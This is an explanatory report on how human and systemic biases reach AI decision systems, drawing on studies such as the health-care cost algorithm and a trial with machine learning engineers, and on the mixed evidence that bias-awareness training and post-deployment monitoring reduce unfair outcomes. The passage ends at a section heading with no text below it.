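# Bias-awareness training and post-deployment monitoring in AI development

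## How people's biases reach AI systems, and two practices meant to catch them

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud investigator. Such a system can treat some groups worse than others even when its developers meant no harm. Advice to developers on preventing this often includes two practices. Bias-awareness training teaches the people who build a system to recognise their own biases while they work. Post-deployment monitoring means tracking how the system treats different groups after its release and correcting any problems.

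### Bias in people and bias in systems

Because training acts on people and monitoring acts on a system's outputs, the kind of bias matters. Unconscious bias, also called implicit bias, is an association with a social group that unintentionally affects a person's judgement. For example, a recruiter may read the same CV less generously under a foreign-sounding name while sincerely believing that the name made no difference. Psychologists often use the implicit association test, a timed sorting task, to infer such associations from differences in reaction speed.

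A cognitive bias is a systematic error of reasoning, and it need not concern social groups. For example, an engineer who clings to the first design that came to mind is anchoring, and one who looks mainly for results that support a hunch shows confirmation bias. System bias, by contrast, occurs when a system's outputs consistently treat one group worse than another without good reason, for instance by wrongly flagging the group's members more often or by passing over members whose need is just as great.

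Any one of these can exist without the others. A team full of prejudice can build a perfectly fair detector of cracks in turbine blades. A programmer who anchors on a poor design may produce something that works equally badly for everyone. And a system can disadvantage a group although its builders held no relevant prejudice and reasoned sensibly, as a case from American health care shows below. (People also use "bias" of political slant in chatbots, which is a separate subject.)

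The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, sorts AI bias by where it comes from. In its Special Publication 1270, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three categories:

- Systemic bias comes from the procedures and practices of institutions that favour some social groups over others. It needs no conscious prejudice, only a majority that follows the existing rules.
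- Human bias covers systematic errors in human thought. Implicit bias and anchoring both belong here, and so do failings of groups, such as groupthink.
- Statistical or computational bias arises when a sample does not represent the population, or when a model's simplifications push its errors in a consistent direction.

These sources combine when an institution's history shapes its records, a person decides to use those records, and a model reproduces the pattern in them. Schwartz and colleagues argue that most remedies deal with datasets and algorithms and overlook the human and systemic sources.

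### Where a person's judgement enters

Most of these systems learn from past cases to predict something about new ones, so someone must first decide what they should predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls this the "target variable", a term it takes from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. The choice is easy for a spam filter, because people roughly agree on what spam is. An employer who wants software to find "good employees" has no such agreement to rely on. If the employer chooses punctuality, and poorer staff live far from the city centre and have longer journeys to work, the target puts them at a disadvantage before anyone has collected any data.

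When choosing data, developers tend to start with the datasets within easy reach and adapt their question to fit, as Schwartz and colleagues observe. Social media posts and online questionnaires are plentiful, but they represent only the people who use those platforms. Cleaning the data also involves judgement. An analyst who deletes incomplete records may delete more from marginalised groups, whose records more often have gaps.

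The system also needs labels, the recorded answers it learns from. Sometimes annotators supply them, for example by marking the sentiment of a message, and their own perceptions affect the labels they choose. In medicine, the label is often a diagnosis. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that social context and scarce resources can influence clinicians' judgement and so make recorded diagnoses differ between populations more than the disease itself does.

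Features are the pieces of information about each case that the system may use. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are more often recorded for people who see doctors often, so a model that relies on them can perform differently for people who seldom do. Removing race or sex from the features does not guarantee that a model is unbiased, because a postcode can reveal race and a browsing history can reveal sex.

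Two more decisions come near the end: the threshold (the score at which the organisation acts) and which groups to compare when testing for fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) measured how much such decisions matter by trying every combination of nine of them, including which features to drop, how to group ages and where to put the threshold. This gave 61,440 combinations, all for the task of predicting from US census survey data which people on low incomes had public health insurance. For each combination, they calculated how far the model's hit rate and false positive rate differed between racial groups. They used the larger gap as their measure of unfairness, from 0 (equal rates) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

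The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They correlated weakly with accuracy (0.19), so a developer who picked the most accurate model would have had little control over its fairness. The most influential decision was how to divide the records between training and testing, which few people would think of as an ethical choice. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the threshold accounted for another 31%.

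Simson and colleagues then kept the models the same and changed only the test, varying whether to compare each racial group separately or lump all minorities together, whether to leave out small groups, and which part of the population to examine. For 94.5% of the models, the score moved by at least 0.9 depending on the test. Some of these extremes probably reflect a handful of people, because the strictest version of the test takes the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. Even so, a developer who is free to choose the test could make a discriminating model look fair, even without acting in bad faith. In a policy paper reprinted in Ferrara's *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Alvarez and colleagues point out that the way people word a system's requirements influences which fairness measure they pick,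 which they treat as an instance of the framing effect, a cognitive bias.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals rely on commercial software to find the patients who will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and costs. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

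Patients with the same score should be about equally ill, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

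The algorithm did not use race as a feature, but its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year because they received less care, so even an accurate forecast of cost would understate their need. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons Black patients received less care, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients. Unconscious bias may well have played a part, then, but among doctors rather than developers.

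Cost was a reasonable thing to predict. The programmes exist partly to save money, and insurance claims record spending in detail. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, it too judged them by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools. To isolate the effect of the choice, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only the target. These were the results for the patients with the highest 3% of scores:

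| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Doctors did little to offset the difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that selected patients at random from each band of scores.

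The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

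### What each practice should achieve

Bias-awareness training, whether a full session or a short reminder during a task, is meant to work through a series of steps, any of which can fail. People have to learn which biases they are prone to, notice when one is affecting their choice of a target, a dataset or a label, look for an alternative, and so build a fairer system before release.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the cost algorithm's failure to a lack of awareness: the data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost. That explanation is plausible, but the missing knowledge was about how American health care generates its bills. A developer could have examined their own feelings about Black patients at length without discovering it. Teaching developers where data come from therefore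 fits this case much better than teaching them about their own associations.

Schwartz and colleagues write in NIST's guidance that human biases work implicitly, so "simply increasing awareness of bias does not ensure control over it". They base this on existing research into human judgement, not on a trial of training for developers. Even when developers notice bias, their organisations may keep them from acting on it. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, who described employers that put speed ahead of ethical reflection and projects in which they had to defend fairness work against deadlines and budgets. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common these pressures are.

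Monitoring is based on the assumption that some bias will get past everybody. Operators compare the system's decisions and errors across groups while it is in use, investigate any gaps, and then retrain, alter or withdraw it. This doesn't depend on people recognizing their own biases, and it can reveal problems that appear only with real users. The drawback is that people may already have been treated unfairly by the time a gap shows.

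Monitoring also involves human judgement about what to measure. A hospital that had checked its cost forecasts by race would have found them close to correct for both groups and seen no problem. Researchers found the disparity only when they compared how ill the patients were.

### Two senses of "feedback loop"

Data from a system in use can make the system fairer or less fair, and people call both effects a "feedback loop". Corrective feedback leads operators to fix the system, for example after a run of complaints from one group or a rise in that group's error rate. In self-reinforcing feedback, a system's outputs shape its later data, so that an initial bias persists or grows. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of voice assistants. Non-native English speakers are less likely to use them, so the recordings that developers collect for the next version come mostly from other people,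 and the gap in performance can widen. Routine retraining is enough to continue this cycle, whereas corrective feedback has no effect until somebody reads it and acts.

The same records can also hide the problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how, once an operator has observed a person's features and outcome, that record can join the pool from which developers build the next model, and how they usually split the pool at random into training and test data. Anything missing from the pool is therefore missing from both. If few non-native speakers appear in a voice assistant's recordings, its overall test score will barely reflect how well it understands them. To find that out, its operators have to look beyond the system's own records, to people who tried the assistant and gave up.

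## What unconscious bias training changes

Offices, hospitals and police forces adopted unconscious bias training well before anyone offered it to AI developers, so most of the evidence on whether it works comes from people who work there and from university students. Researchers have looked for changes in what people know about bias, their scores on the implicit association test (IAT), the attitudes they state, and what they do. Only a change in what developers do could make an AI system fairer, because a developer who learns about bias but picks the same target and the same data will build the same model.

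### A typical session

*Unconscious bias training* (Atewologun, Cornish and Tresh, 2018), an assessment for Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, lists the parts that most sessions share. Participants take an implicit association test (IAT), and a trainer explains their results. The trainer then explains the theory that people use mental shortcuts to judge each other quickly, and that these shortcuts draw on stereotypes a person may consciously reject. Examples or statistics show the harm this can do at work.

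The last part of the training covers techniques for countering bias. Some try to weaken the bias itself, for instance by having people think of individuals who defy a stereotype. Others limit its effect on decisions, such as hiding names on applications or asking every candidate the same questions.

*A mixed-methods evaluation of unconscious racial bias training for NHS senior practitioners*, by Pennington, Bliss and colleagues, describes a four-hour online workshop for senior nurses and midwives in Britain. Groups of up to ten people did seven activities, each followed by a discussion. Participants examined their own stereotypes, reflected on experiences of discrimination, and learned terms such as the halo effect (letting one good quality influence the whole judgement of a person). The workshop ended with figures on racial inequality in the health service and a quiz. A month later, the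 researchers asked participants how they had used the training.

Many courses have no such follow-up. Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers*, reviewed 77 studies of training for clinicians and students. The courses averaged about 5.7 hours and ranged from about half an hour to 50 hours. Just over half took place on a single day, which leaves little chance to practise a new habit and come back with questions.

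### What the IAT measures

In the race version of the IAT, faces and words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts them as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, one key is for White faces and good words, and the other is for Black faces and bad words. Another round swaps the pairing. Someone who more readily associates White people with good things should sort faster when White faces and good words share a key.

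The usual score, called D, divides the difference in speed by the person's own variability:

D = (average time with one pairing − average time with the other) ÷ standard deviation of the person's times

Someone who averages 800 milliseconds with one pairing and 700 with the other, with a standard deviation of 250, gets a D of 0.4. Zero means equal speed. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow or erratic people from getting high scores just because their times vary more. *Understanding and Using the Brief Implicit Association Test* (Nosek, Bar-Anan and colleagues, 2014) compared ways of scoring a shortened version of the test and found that D performed best.

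Even with a good scoring rule, the same person can get quite different scores on different days. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critic's blog post, collects the figures. When people took the test twice within a few hours, their scores correlated at about 0.4, and in the largest study, with a gap of a few days, the correlations were 0.22 to 0.30. A perfectly repeatable test would give 1. A correlation of 0.3 is usually interpreted to mean that about 70% of the variation between people on a given day is noise or passing influence. A participant who is told they have a "moderate preference" may therefore get a different result a week later. Averages over large groups are much less affected, and Brian Nosek, one of the researchers who developed the test, has warned against using it to predict what an individual will do.

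Researchers also disagree about whether scores predict behaviour well. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, cite some evidence that implicit measures predict behaviour better than questionnaires do on socially sensitive subjects, but they also cite analyses that cast doubt on this. In health care, the link seems to depend on the behaviour. Hagiwara and colleagues report that clinicians' implicit prejudice, a general negative feeling towards a group, is consistently linked to how well they communicate with patients. But several reviews found little evidence linking it to the treatments they recommend. Specific stereotypes, such as a belief that one group is prone to addiction, may matter more for treatment recommendations, but two thirds of the courses did not specify whether they addressed prejudice, stereotypes or both.

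### Effects on knowledge, test scores and stated attitudes

Knowledge is the easiest of the four to change. Pennington and colleagues' 49 participants rated their awareness of racial bias higher after the workshop than before, but there was no comparison group. Worden, McLean and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD*, surveying New York City police officers before a one-day course on some days and after it on others. The course moderately improved officers' knowledge of the science, although many still understood it poorly, and some of the gain had faded 2 to 13 months later. Expensive formats may not be necessary. In a randomised comparison at Google in 2013, which Atewologun and colleagues describe, a video of a workshop raised employees' self-reported awareness as much as the live workshop did.

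The broadest evidence on IAT scores is a 2019 analysis by Forscher and colleagues, which combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare many procedures at once even when few studies compare any two of them directly. The exercises that reduced bias most either retrained associations, for example by pairing a group with positive words, or gave people a goal such as responding without prejudice. They lowered scores on implicit measures by 0.23 to 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of 0.25 means that the average person who did the exercise scored as less biased than about 60% of those who did not.

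Even that probably overstates the effect. Small studies tended to report larger effects than precise ones, and non-significant results were suspiciously rare, which suggests that some disappointing studies were never published. Most of the studies used a single brief exercise, usually with students, and some concerned subjects such as health and addiction rather than prejudice. Frederick Herbert, in a post for *LSE Business Review*, points to a systematic review of 30 articles that looked only at prejudice and stereotypes and reached a similarly cautious conclusion. In that review, exposure to people who defy a stereotype usually lowered bias scores, at least briefly, while exercises in taking another group's perspective mostly failed.

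The gains also tend to disappear quickly. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Calvin Lai and colleagues (2016) tested a set of brief exercises on American undergraduates. According to Atewologun and colleagues, five of the exercises lowered scores on the race IAT immediately, but none of the effects remained at a follow-up a few days later. One of the five was an instruction to fake the test, so a lower score doesn't always mean that an association has weakened.

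Forscher and colleagues found effects on stated attitudes below 0.2 standard deviations, generally smaller than those on implicit measures. The best workplace evidence comes from *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019), an experiment at a large global company. The researchers randomly assigned 3,016 employee volunteers to either an hour-long online course on bias or a similar-looking course on active listening and psychological safety. The bias course included an IAT with feedback, strategies against stereotyping, and practice on realistic workplace scenarios.

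When surveyed at the end of the course, employees who had taken the bias course expressed more support for women (by 0.15 standard deviations) and were more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people (by 0.22). The rise in support came almost entirely from employees outside the United States, whose support had been lower to begin with. Because the survey came at the end of the course, some employees may have given the answers they thought the company wanted.

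### Effects on behaviour

Few researchers have checked what people do after training. Of the 18 studies that met Atewologun and colleagues' standards, ten evaluated training that aimed to change behaviour, but only two measured behaviour. The others relied on substitutes such as people's intentions. Of the 77 studies that Hagiwara and colleagues reviewed, five measured clinicians' behaviour and none measured what happened to patients. Only seven were randomised trials, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour.

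Much of the training is based on the theory that weakening people's unconscious associations makes their behaviour fairer. Forscher and colleagues tested this in 63 samples with data on both implicit bias and behaviour, and found no sign that changes in implicit scores led to changes in behaviour. Directly retraining associations changed behaviour by only 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that noisy measures could be hiding a real connection. But in a handful of experiments, making people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations without a detectable change in implicit scores.

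Chang and colleagues followed the employees for several months through company programmes with no visible link to the bias course. Overall, people who had taken the course chose no more women for informal mentoring, nominated no more women for recognition, and were no keener to talk to a new female colleague than to a male one. Some subgroups did respond. For every five American women who took the course, about one extra woman was invited to a mentoring coffee, largely because the participants sought advice from senior colleagues. This was a benefit, but it came from women acting on their own behalf, whereas the training was supposed to change how other people treated them.

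The New York police department put groups of commands through the course in random order between May 2018 and April 2019, so officers still waiting for it served as a comparison for those who had taken it. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits an organisation that intends to train everyone. *Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) used records of actual decisions by 14,471 officers to look for changes in racial and ethnic disparities in stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and use of force. None of the estimated effects was statistically significant.

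Worden told the radio station WCLK (2020) that this was a "null result", which neither proves nor disproves that the training works. Other factors that determine whom the police stop could easily hide a small effect. The 2020 report also gives two reasons why there may have been little effect to find. When surveyed later, 42% of officers had not tried to apply the training in the past month. Also, nobody had shown that officers' unconscious biases cause the disparities. If they don't, even perfect training might leave the disparities in place. Similarly, an AI system can be unfair for reasons unrelated to its developers' unconscious associations, as the health-care cost algorithm was.

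The programme with the most encouraging record treats prejudice as a habit. *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* (Devine, Forscher and colleagues, 2012) reports the original experiment. All the students took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) and learned their results, and a randomly chosen group also had a 45-minute session on how bias works, the harm it does and ways to counter it. The trained students had lower IAT scores up to eight weeks later and became more concerned about discrimination.

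A larger replication with 292 students, *Breaking the prejudice habit* (Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, 2017), found instead that IAT scores fell in the trained and untrained groups alike. Without a control group, that fall would have looked like an effect of the training. However, when the researchers recruited some of the students again two years later, the trained ones were more likely to object on a public forum to an essay that endorsed racial stereotypes. The researchers concluded that lasting changes in knowledge and beliefs matter more than changes in implicit bias. The forum result comes from a subsample, though, and concerns speaking up about prejudice, which is easier than noticing one's own.

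A version on gender for university staff produced mixed results too. Atewologun and colleagues rate the randomised trial, which covered 92 departments at the University of Wisconsin, as extremely rigorous. The 2.5-hour workshop made staff more aware of their biases but did not change their IAT scores or, overall, what they did to promote equality. Staff did do more to promote equality in departments where at least a quarter of them attended. Colleagues who train together may support one another afterwards, or departments with high attendance may have been keener to begin with. Citing a 2017 follow-up, Scott (2023) also credits the programme with more equitable hiring of women, which would be a more important result than any change in awareness.

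### Can training backfire?

In the UK government's *Unconscious bias and diversity training* (2020), the Behavioural Insights Team found no evidence that unconscious bias training changes behaviour. It also warned that training might make matters worse if people resent compulsory sessions, are reminded of stereotypes, or assume afterwards that the problem is solved. The team presents these effects as hypotheses, and there is little evidence for them.

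In an often-cited study of 830 American companies over 30 years, mandatory diversity training was associated with either no change or a decrease in the number of women in management. But companies with a problem may be more likely to make training mandatory. Atewologun and colleagues cite a 2012 British benchmark that points the other way. Half of the organisations that recruited ethnic minorities well had mandatory unconscious bias training for recruiters, compared with 5% of those that recruited few. Both findings are correlations, so neither can establish what effect the training had.

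Some versions of the training may well do harm, but there is no good evidence that it usually does. In a trial with 18 American health-care teams, trained staff were more likely to believe that stereotypes can be useful and that biases cannot be changed, and patients rated their contact with office staff less favourably than patients in the comparison group did. The course had stressed that stereotyping is universal, which participants may have taken as an excuse. In a Dutch experiment with 176 students and university employees, reading about the theory of implicit gender bias raised ratings of a female job applicant but also lowered ratings of an identical male one, to the point of bias against men. Chang and colleagues looked for a backlash in their much larger experiment and found none, although their course was voluntary and most of the employees already held fairly progressive views.

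### Training as one part of a programme

Herbert accepts most of this evidence but defends the training, arguing that critics expect too much of it. People seldom correct a bias they have never heard of, so awareness is usually necessary for change, though not sufficient. Training can also signal that managers take discrimination seriously. Herbert adds that experiments on psychology students, including one that gave them the drug propranolol, provide little evidence about a course for civil servants, and that the government should have run a trial of its course before dropping it.

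Atewologun and colleagues also recommend training only as one part of a wider strategy that changes an organisation's procedures. Miller reaches much the same view for the police in *Can police training reduce ethnic/racial disparities in stop and search?*, a report on a British trial at several sites. This is a reasonable defence of training, but it implies that much of any improvement must come from other measures. To find out what the training adds, an organisation would have to introduce the new procedures everywhere and the training only in some places.

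Some of those other measures do not depend on self-awareness. *Disrupting the Effects of Implicit Bias* describes several cases in which police forces limited officers' discretion over whom to stop and search, and the influence of racial bias on searches fell markedly.

Short, specific instructions given just before a decision have the strongest recent support of any training design. In *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring* (2025), Arslan, Chang and colleagues tested a seven-minute video at a global engineering company. They randomly assigned managers to receive the video, or not, immediately before choosing whom to interview. Two senior executives in the video asked managers to judge candidates on skills and to consider what perspectives their team lacked. The video was diversity training and did not include an IAT. The analysis included all 10,433 vacancies, whether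 or not the manager had watched the video.

The chance that a shortlist included a woman rose by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 12%, but hiring of women did not rise significantly. Hiring of candidates from abroad rose by 2.1 points, or 20%, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. A version about effective teams that didn't mention diversity made no significant difference. Since the company had openly asked for more diverse hires, managers may simply have done as they were told, and the trial cannot show whether they judged anyone more fairly. It does suggest that telling people what to do when they are choosing can work where general lessons about bias have not.

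### How common the training is now

Bias training was common in large American organisations by 2019. *Does Diversity Training Work the Way It's Supposed To?* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports that virtually all Fortune 500 companies offer diversity training, a broader category that often includes unconscious bias. According to the Council on Criminal Justice, 69% of 150 large police departments offered implicit bias training in 2019. Britain's government decided against the training earlier than America's did, announcing in December 2020 that it would phase it out of government departments.

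The American retreat began in earnest in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and told contractors to certify that none of theirs broke anti-discrimination law. *A research-backed training method that improves hiring outcomes* (Chilazi, Arslan and colleagues, 2025) describes generic diversity training as increasingly out of favour with companies. The 2019 figures therefore probably overstate how common such training is today, though it is unclear by how much.

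Health care has its own reason to continue bias training, because federal orders do not repeal state laws. In 2024, Hagiwara and colleagues counted eight states that required clinicians to take implicit bias training. Many clinicians are unenthusiastic about it. In *Evaluating Modern Implicit Bias Training in the Urology Workforce* (2025), a survey of 84 urology staff, 67% said their department made bias training mandatory, and 44% thought the training had done any good.

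## Training and reminding the people who build models

The trials of bias training described so far involved managers, students, clinicians and police officers. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) instead studied people who build predictive models. They randomly assigned about 400 machine learning engineers different data and advice, then judged each intervention by examining 8.2 million predictions from the engineers' algorithms.

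### How the experiment worked

Every engineer had to write an algorithm that predicts maths performance from the biographical details on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The records came from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a standardised maths test, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real score. Employers can rarely do this because they never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have performed.

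About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task counted as graded homework. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% of them had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The rest were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

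- The control group received training data with a realistic flaw in who was included.
- A second group received representative data.
- A third group received the flawed data and a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth group received the flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct such flaws.

When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*, they called the flawed data a "dataset of convenience". It covered people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, which skewed it against women. The 20,000 people in the final test were representative, so an engineer who noticed the skew and corrected for it would make more accurate predictions. The engineers had incentives to be accurate, since freelancers competed for prizes and students had to reach a set accuracy to pass. Within each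 group, the researchers randomly varied the pass mark and the extra credit for doing better, to see whether stronger incentives helped.

The test cases also included applicants who were identical except for gender. If an algorithm predicted different scores for two such applicants, the difference could only come from how it used gender.

### What made the models less biased

Giving engineers representative data did the most to reduce bias in their algorithms, and the researchers concluded that biased predictions come mostly from biased training data. A third of the benefit came through the engineers' effort. Those with better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the incentives, because an extra hour's work achieves more when the data are good.

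The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. In this statistical sense, bias is a consistent error in one direction, and variance is the scatter of predictions around their own average. Average squared error is the sum of the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose three women would each score 260 on the maths test, and an algorithm predicts 230, 250 and 270. The predictions are 10 points too low on average, and their mean squared error is 367 (100 from bias and 267 from variance). A more careful engineer's algorithm might predict 245, 250 and 255. The mean squared error falls to 117, but the predictions are still 10 points too low on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think that the reminder had solved the problem.

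The technical paper covered standard corrections for a sample that does not match the population. One is to give some records more weight. If women make up 20% of the training data but 50% of the population, each woman's record counts 2.5 times (0.5 ÷ 0.2) and each man's 0.625 times (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Another is to add artificial records that resemble those of under-represented people. Neither method is foolproof. For example, weighting by gender alone will not correct the data if the women in it differ from women in general, which is likely in a sample built around stereotypes.

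Engineers who understood this guidance did reduce bias, but most did not follow it and ended up with worse algorithms than the engineers who had only the reminder. When they registered the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the techniques. The researchers assigned the paper at random but could not randomly assign understanding, which weakens the evidence that the guidance itself reduced bias. The engineers who understood it may have been better programmers anyway.

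The engineers also took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about gender and careers. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low IAT scores wrote less biased code. This counts against training that tries to make models fairer by changing people's implicit associations. But individual IAT scores are so unreliable that the study could have missed a modest link, and only about 5% of the engineers, some 20 people, were Black or Latino.

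Apart from the one-third figure, the researchers' summary gives no effect sizes for these results. That is enough to rank better data well above reminders, but not to estimate how much a company would gain from either.

### Why it helped to combine different people's models

Although no group of engineers was less biased than another, people in the same group tended to make the same mistakes. Algorithms written by two men were especially likely to go wrong on the same applicants, so averaging the predictions of a man's algorithm and a woman's cancelled out more error than averaging those of two men's.

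The size of this benefit depends on how closely the errors match. If two algorithms each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If two algorithms are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors correlate at 0.6, the average of their predictions is typically wrong by 8.9 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by only 7.1 points. (These correlations are invented for illustration.) Averaging does not reduce a bias that both algorithms share, so if each predicts women's scores 10 points too low, the average will also be 10 points too low.

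VentureBeat explains in its revised story that individuals of every group were about equally biased, so this finding does not show that men write more biased code. It had to correct the story's headline and text after misinterpreting the research. The researchers combined algorithms that people had built separately. They did not test mixed teams working together on one algorithm, where colleagues may talk each other into the same mistake.

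Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of the results may be specific to their setting. Most participants were early in their careers, and all of them did one task with one kind of flaw. The task also rewarded fairness indirectly, because correcting the skew improved the score. Engineers get no such reward when their company tests a model on data with the same skew as the training data. A warning about unrepresentative data also would not have helped much with the health-care cost algorithm, whose main flaw was the outcome it was built to predict.

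### Practising better design decisions

Training might achieve more than a reminder if it gives people something specific to do. In *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025) tested a one-hour workshop on three cognitive biases: anchoring, confirmation bias and optimism bias (overestimating the chance that things will go well). They measured how people reasoned about software design, so the experiment is not direct evidence of whether a system treats groups fairly.

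The participants were 20 practitioners and 16 students, in pairs who had worked on the same software system. Each pair first described their system to a researcher. One of the two, chosen at random, then attended the workshop while the other took a break. After another break, long enough for a meal, each separately spent up to half an hour suggesting improvements to the system while thinking aloud. Comparing two people who knew the same system kept differences between projects from distorting the result.

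The workshop began with a short lecture on how cognitive biases affect design. Participants then worked on a fictional design problem, and a researcher helped them apply three techniques: list several solutions before choosing one, name at least one drawback of a solution, and name at least one risk. A drawback is certain, such as the price of a licence, whereas a risk may never happen.

Afterwards, a researcher classified excerpts of what people had said, in random order and without knowing who had attended. The results cover 16 pairs, because the team changed the procedure after a pilot with the first two.

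| Average per person | Without workshop | With workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that were biased | 49.9% | 23.1% |
| Signs of anchoring | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Signs of optimism bias | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Signs of confirmation bias | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Mentions of alternative solutions | 1.8 | 3.8 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for confirmation bias. In 14 of the 16 pairs, the workshop participant had a lower share of biased arguments. Practitioners initially showed more bias than students, perhaps because they were attached to systems they had spent years on, but they also improved more.

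These effects are large for an hour-long workshop, but the way they were measured favours it. The researchers counted a statement as anchored if someone backed a solution without giving facts or considering alternatives, and the workshop had just taught people to mention alternatives. Participants may have learned to argue more thoroughly without choosing better designs, and nobody assessed the designs. The comparison group only had a break, so an hour spent discussing design might have worked as well. Participants were also tested the same day, when the techniques were fresh in their minds.

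Borowa and colleagues looked closely at the participants who did badly. One student had already read Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases and felt confident about the subject. Another participant, who may have rushed, discussed 19 design decisions while their partner discussed 9. A chief technology officer who seemed to find the workshop trivial used the techniques less than a colleague who had not attended. In the pilot, where pairs discussed their ideas together, a manager dominated the conversation and the subordinate held back. These are single cases, but they are reasons to include senior staff in training and to have people write down their views before a meeting.

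### Teaching developers where bias comes from

A developer also needs to know how bias gets into a model. In *I'm Not Confident in Debiasing AI Systems Since I Know Too Little*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) built two online tutorials on gender bias and tried them with 18 researchers, developers, product managers and students, none of whom had professional experience of removing bias from an AI system.

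The first tutorial is about recruitment. Learners compare two sets of hiring records, one of which includes women who performed well but were not hired. They train a model on each set and see which new candidates the models would choose. Then they edit the biased records and retrain, and finally train a model that ignores gender. The second tutorial uses an autocomplete system trained on phrases such as "woman nurse" and "man engineer". Learners swap the genders and watch the predictions change.

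Before the tutorials, five of the 18 participants could identify which scenarios involved gender bias; afterwards, nine could. The number who correctly identified methods of reducing bias rose from four to ten. They answered the same questions three times, and the study had no comparison group, so practice may account for some of the gain. Nearly half still gave wrong answers at the end of the session, which lasted about an hour. The researchers did not check whether anyone went on to build a fairer system.

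The recruitment tutorial teaches people to leave gender out of a model, but other features can act as proxies for gender. A developer could therefore finish the tutorial more confident and still build a biased model.

Several participants doubted they could use what they had learned. One, who managed a chatbot that taught English to children, had proposed replacing its gentle, stereotypically female character with a more adventurous one. Her manager refused because the priority was to release the product quickly. Another participant said that developers "can only do what they are told".

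Malone-Gawu's interviewees had similar experiences. They wanted developers to stay aware of their own thinking throughout a project, but thought this would achieve little without accountability and a wider range of participants. Some said that good intentions at the start of a project faded under vague policies and rapid development. If that is typical, a single training session at the start is badly timed.

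### Cognitive biases when coding with AI

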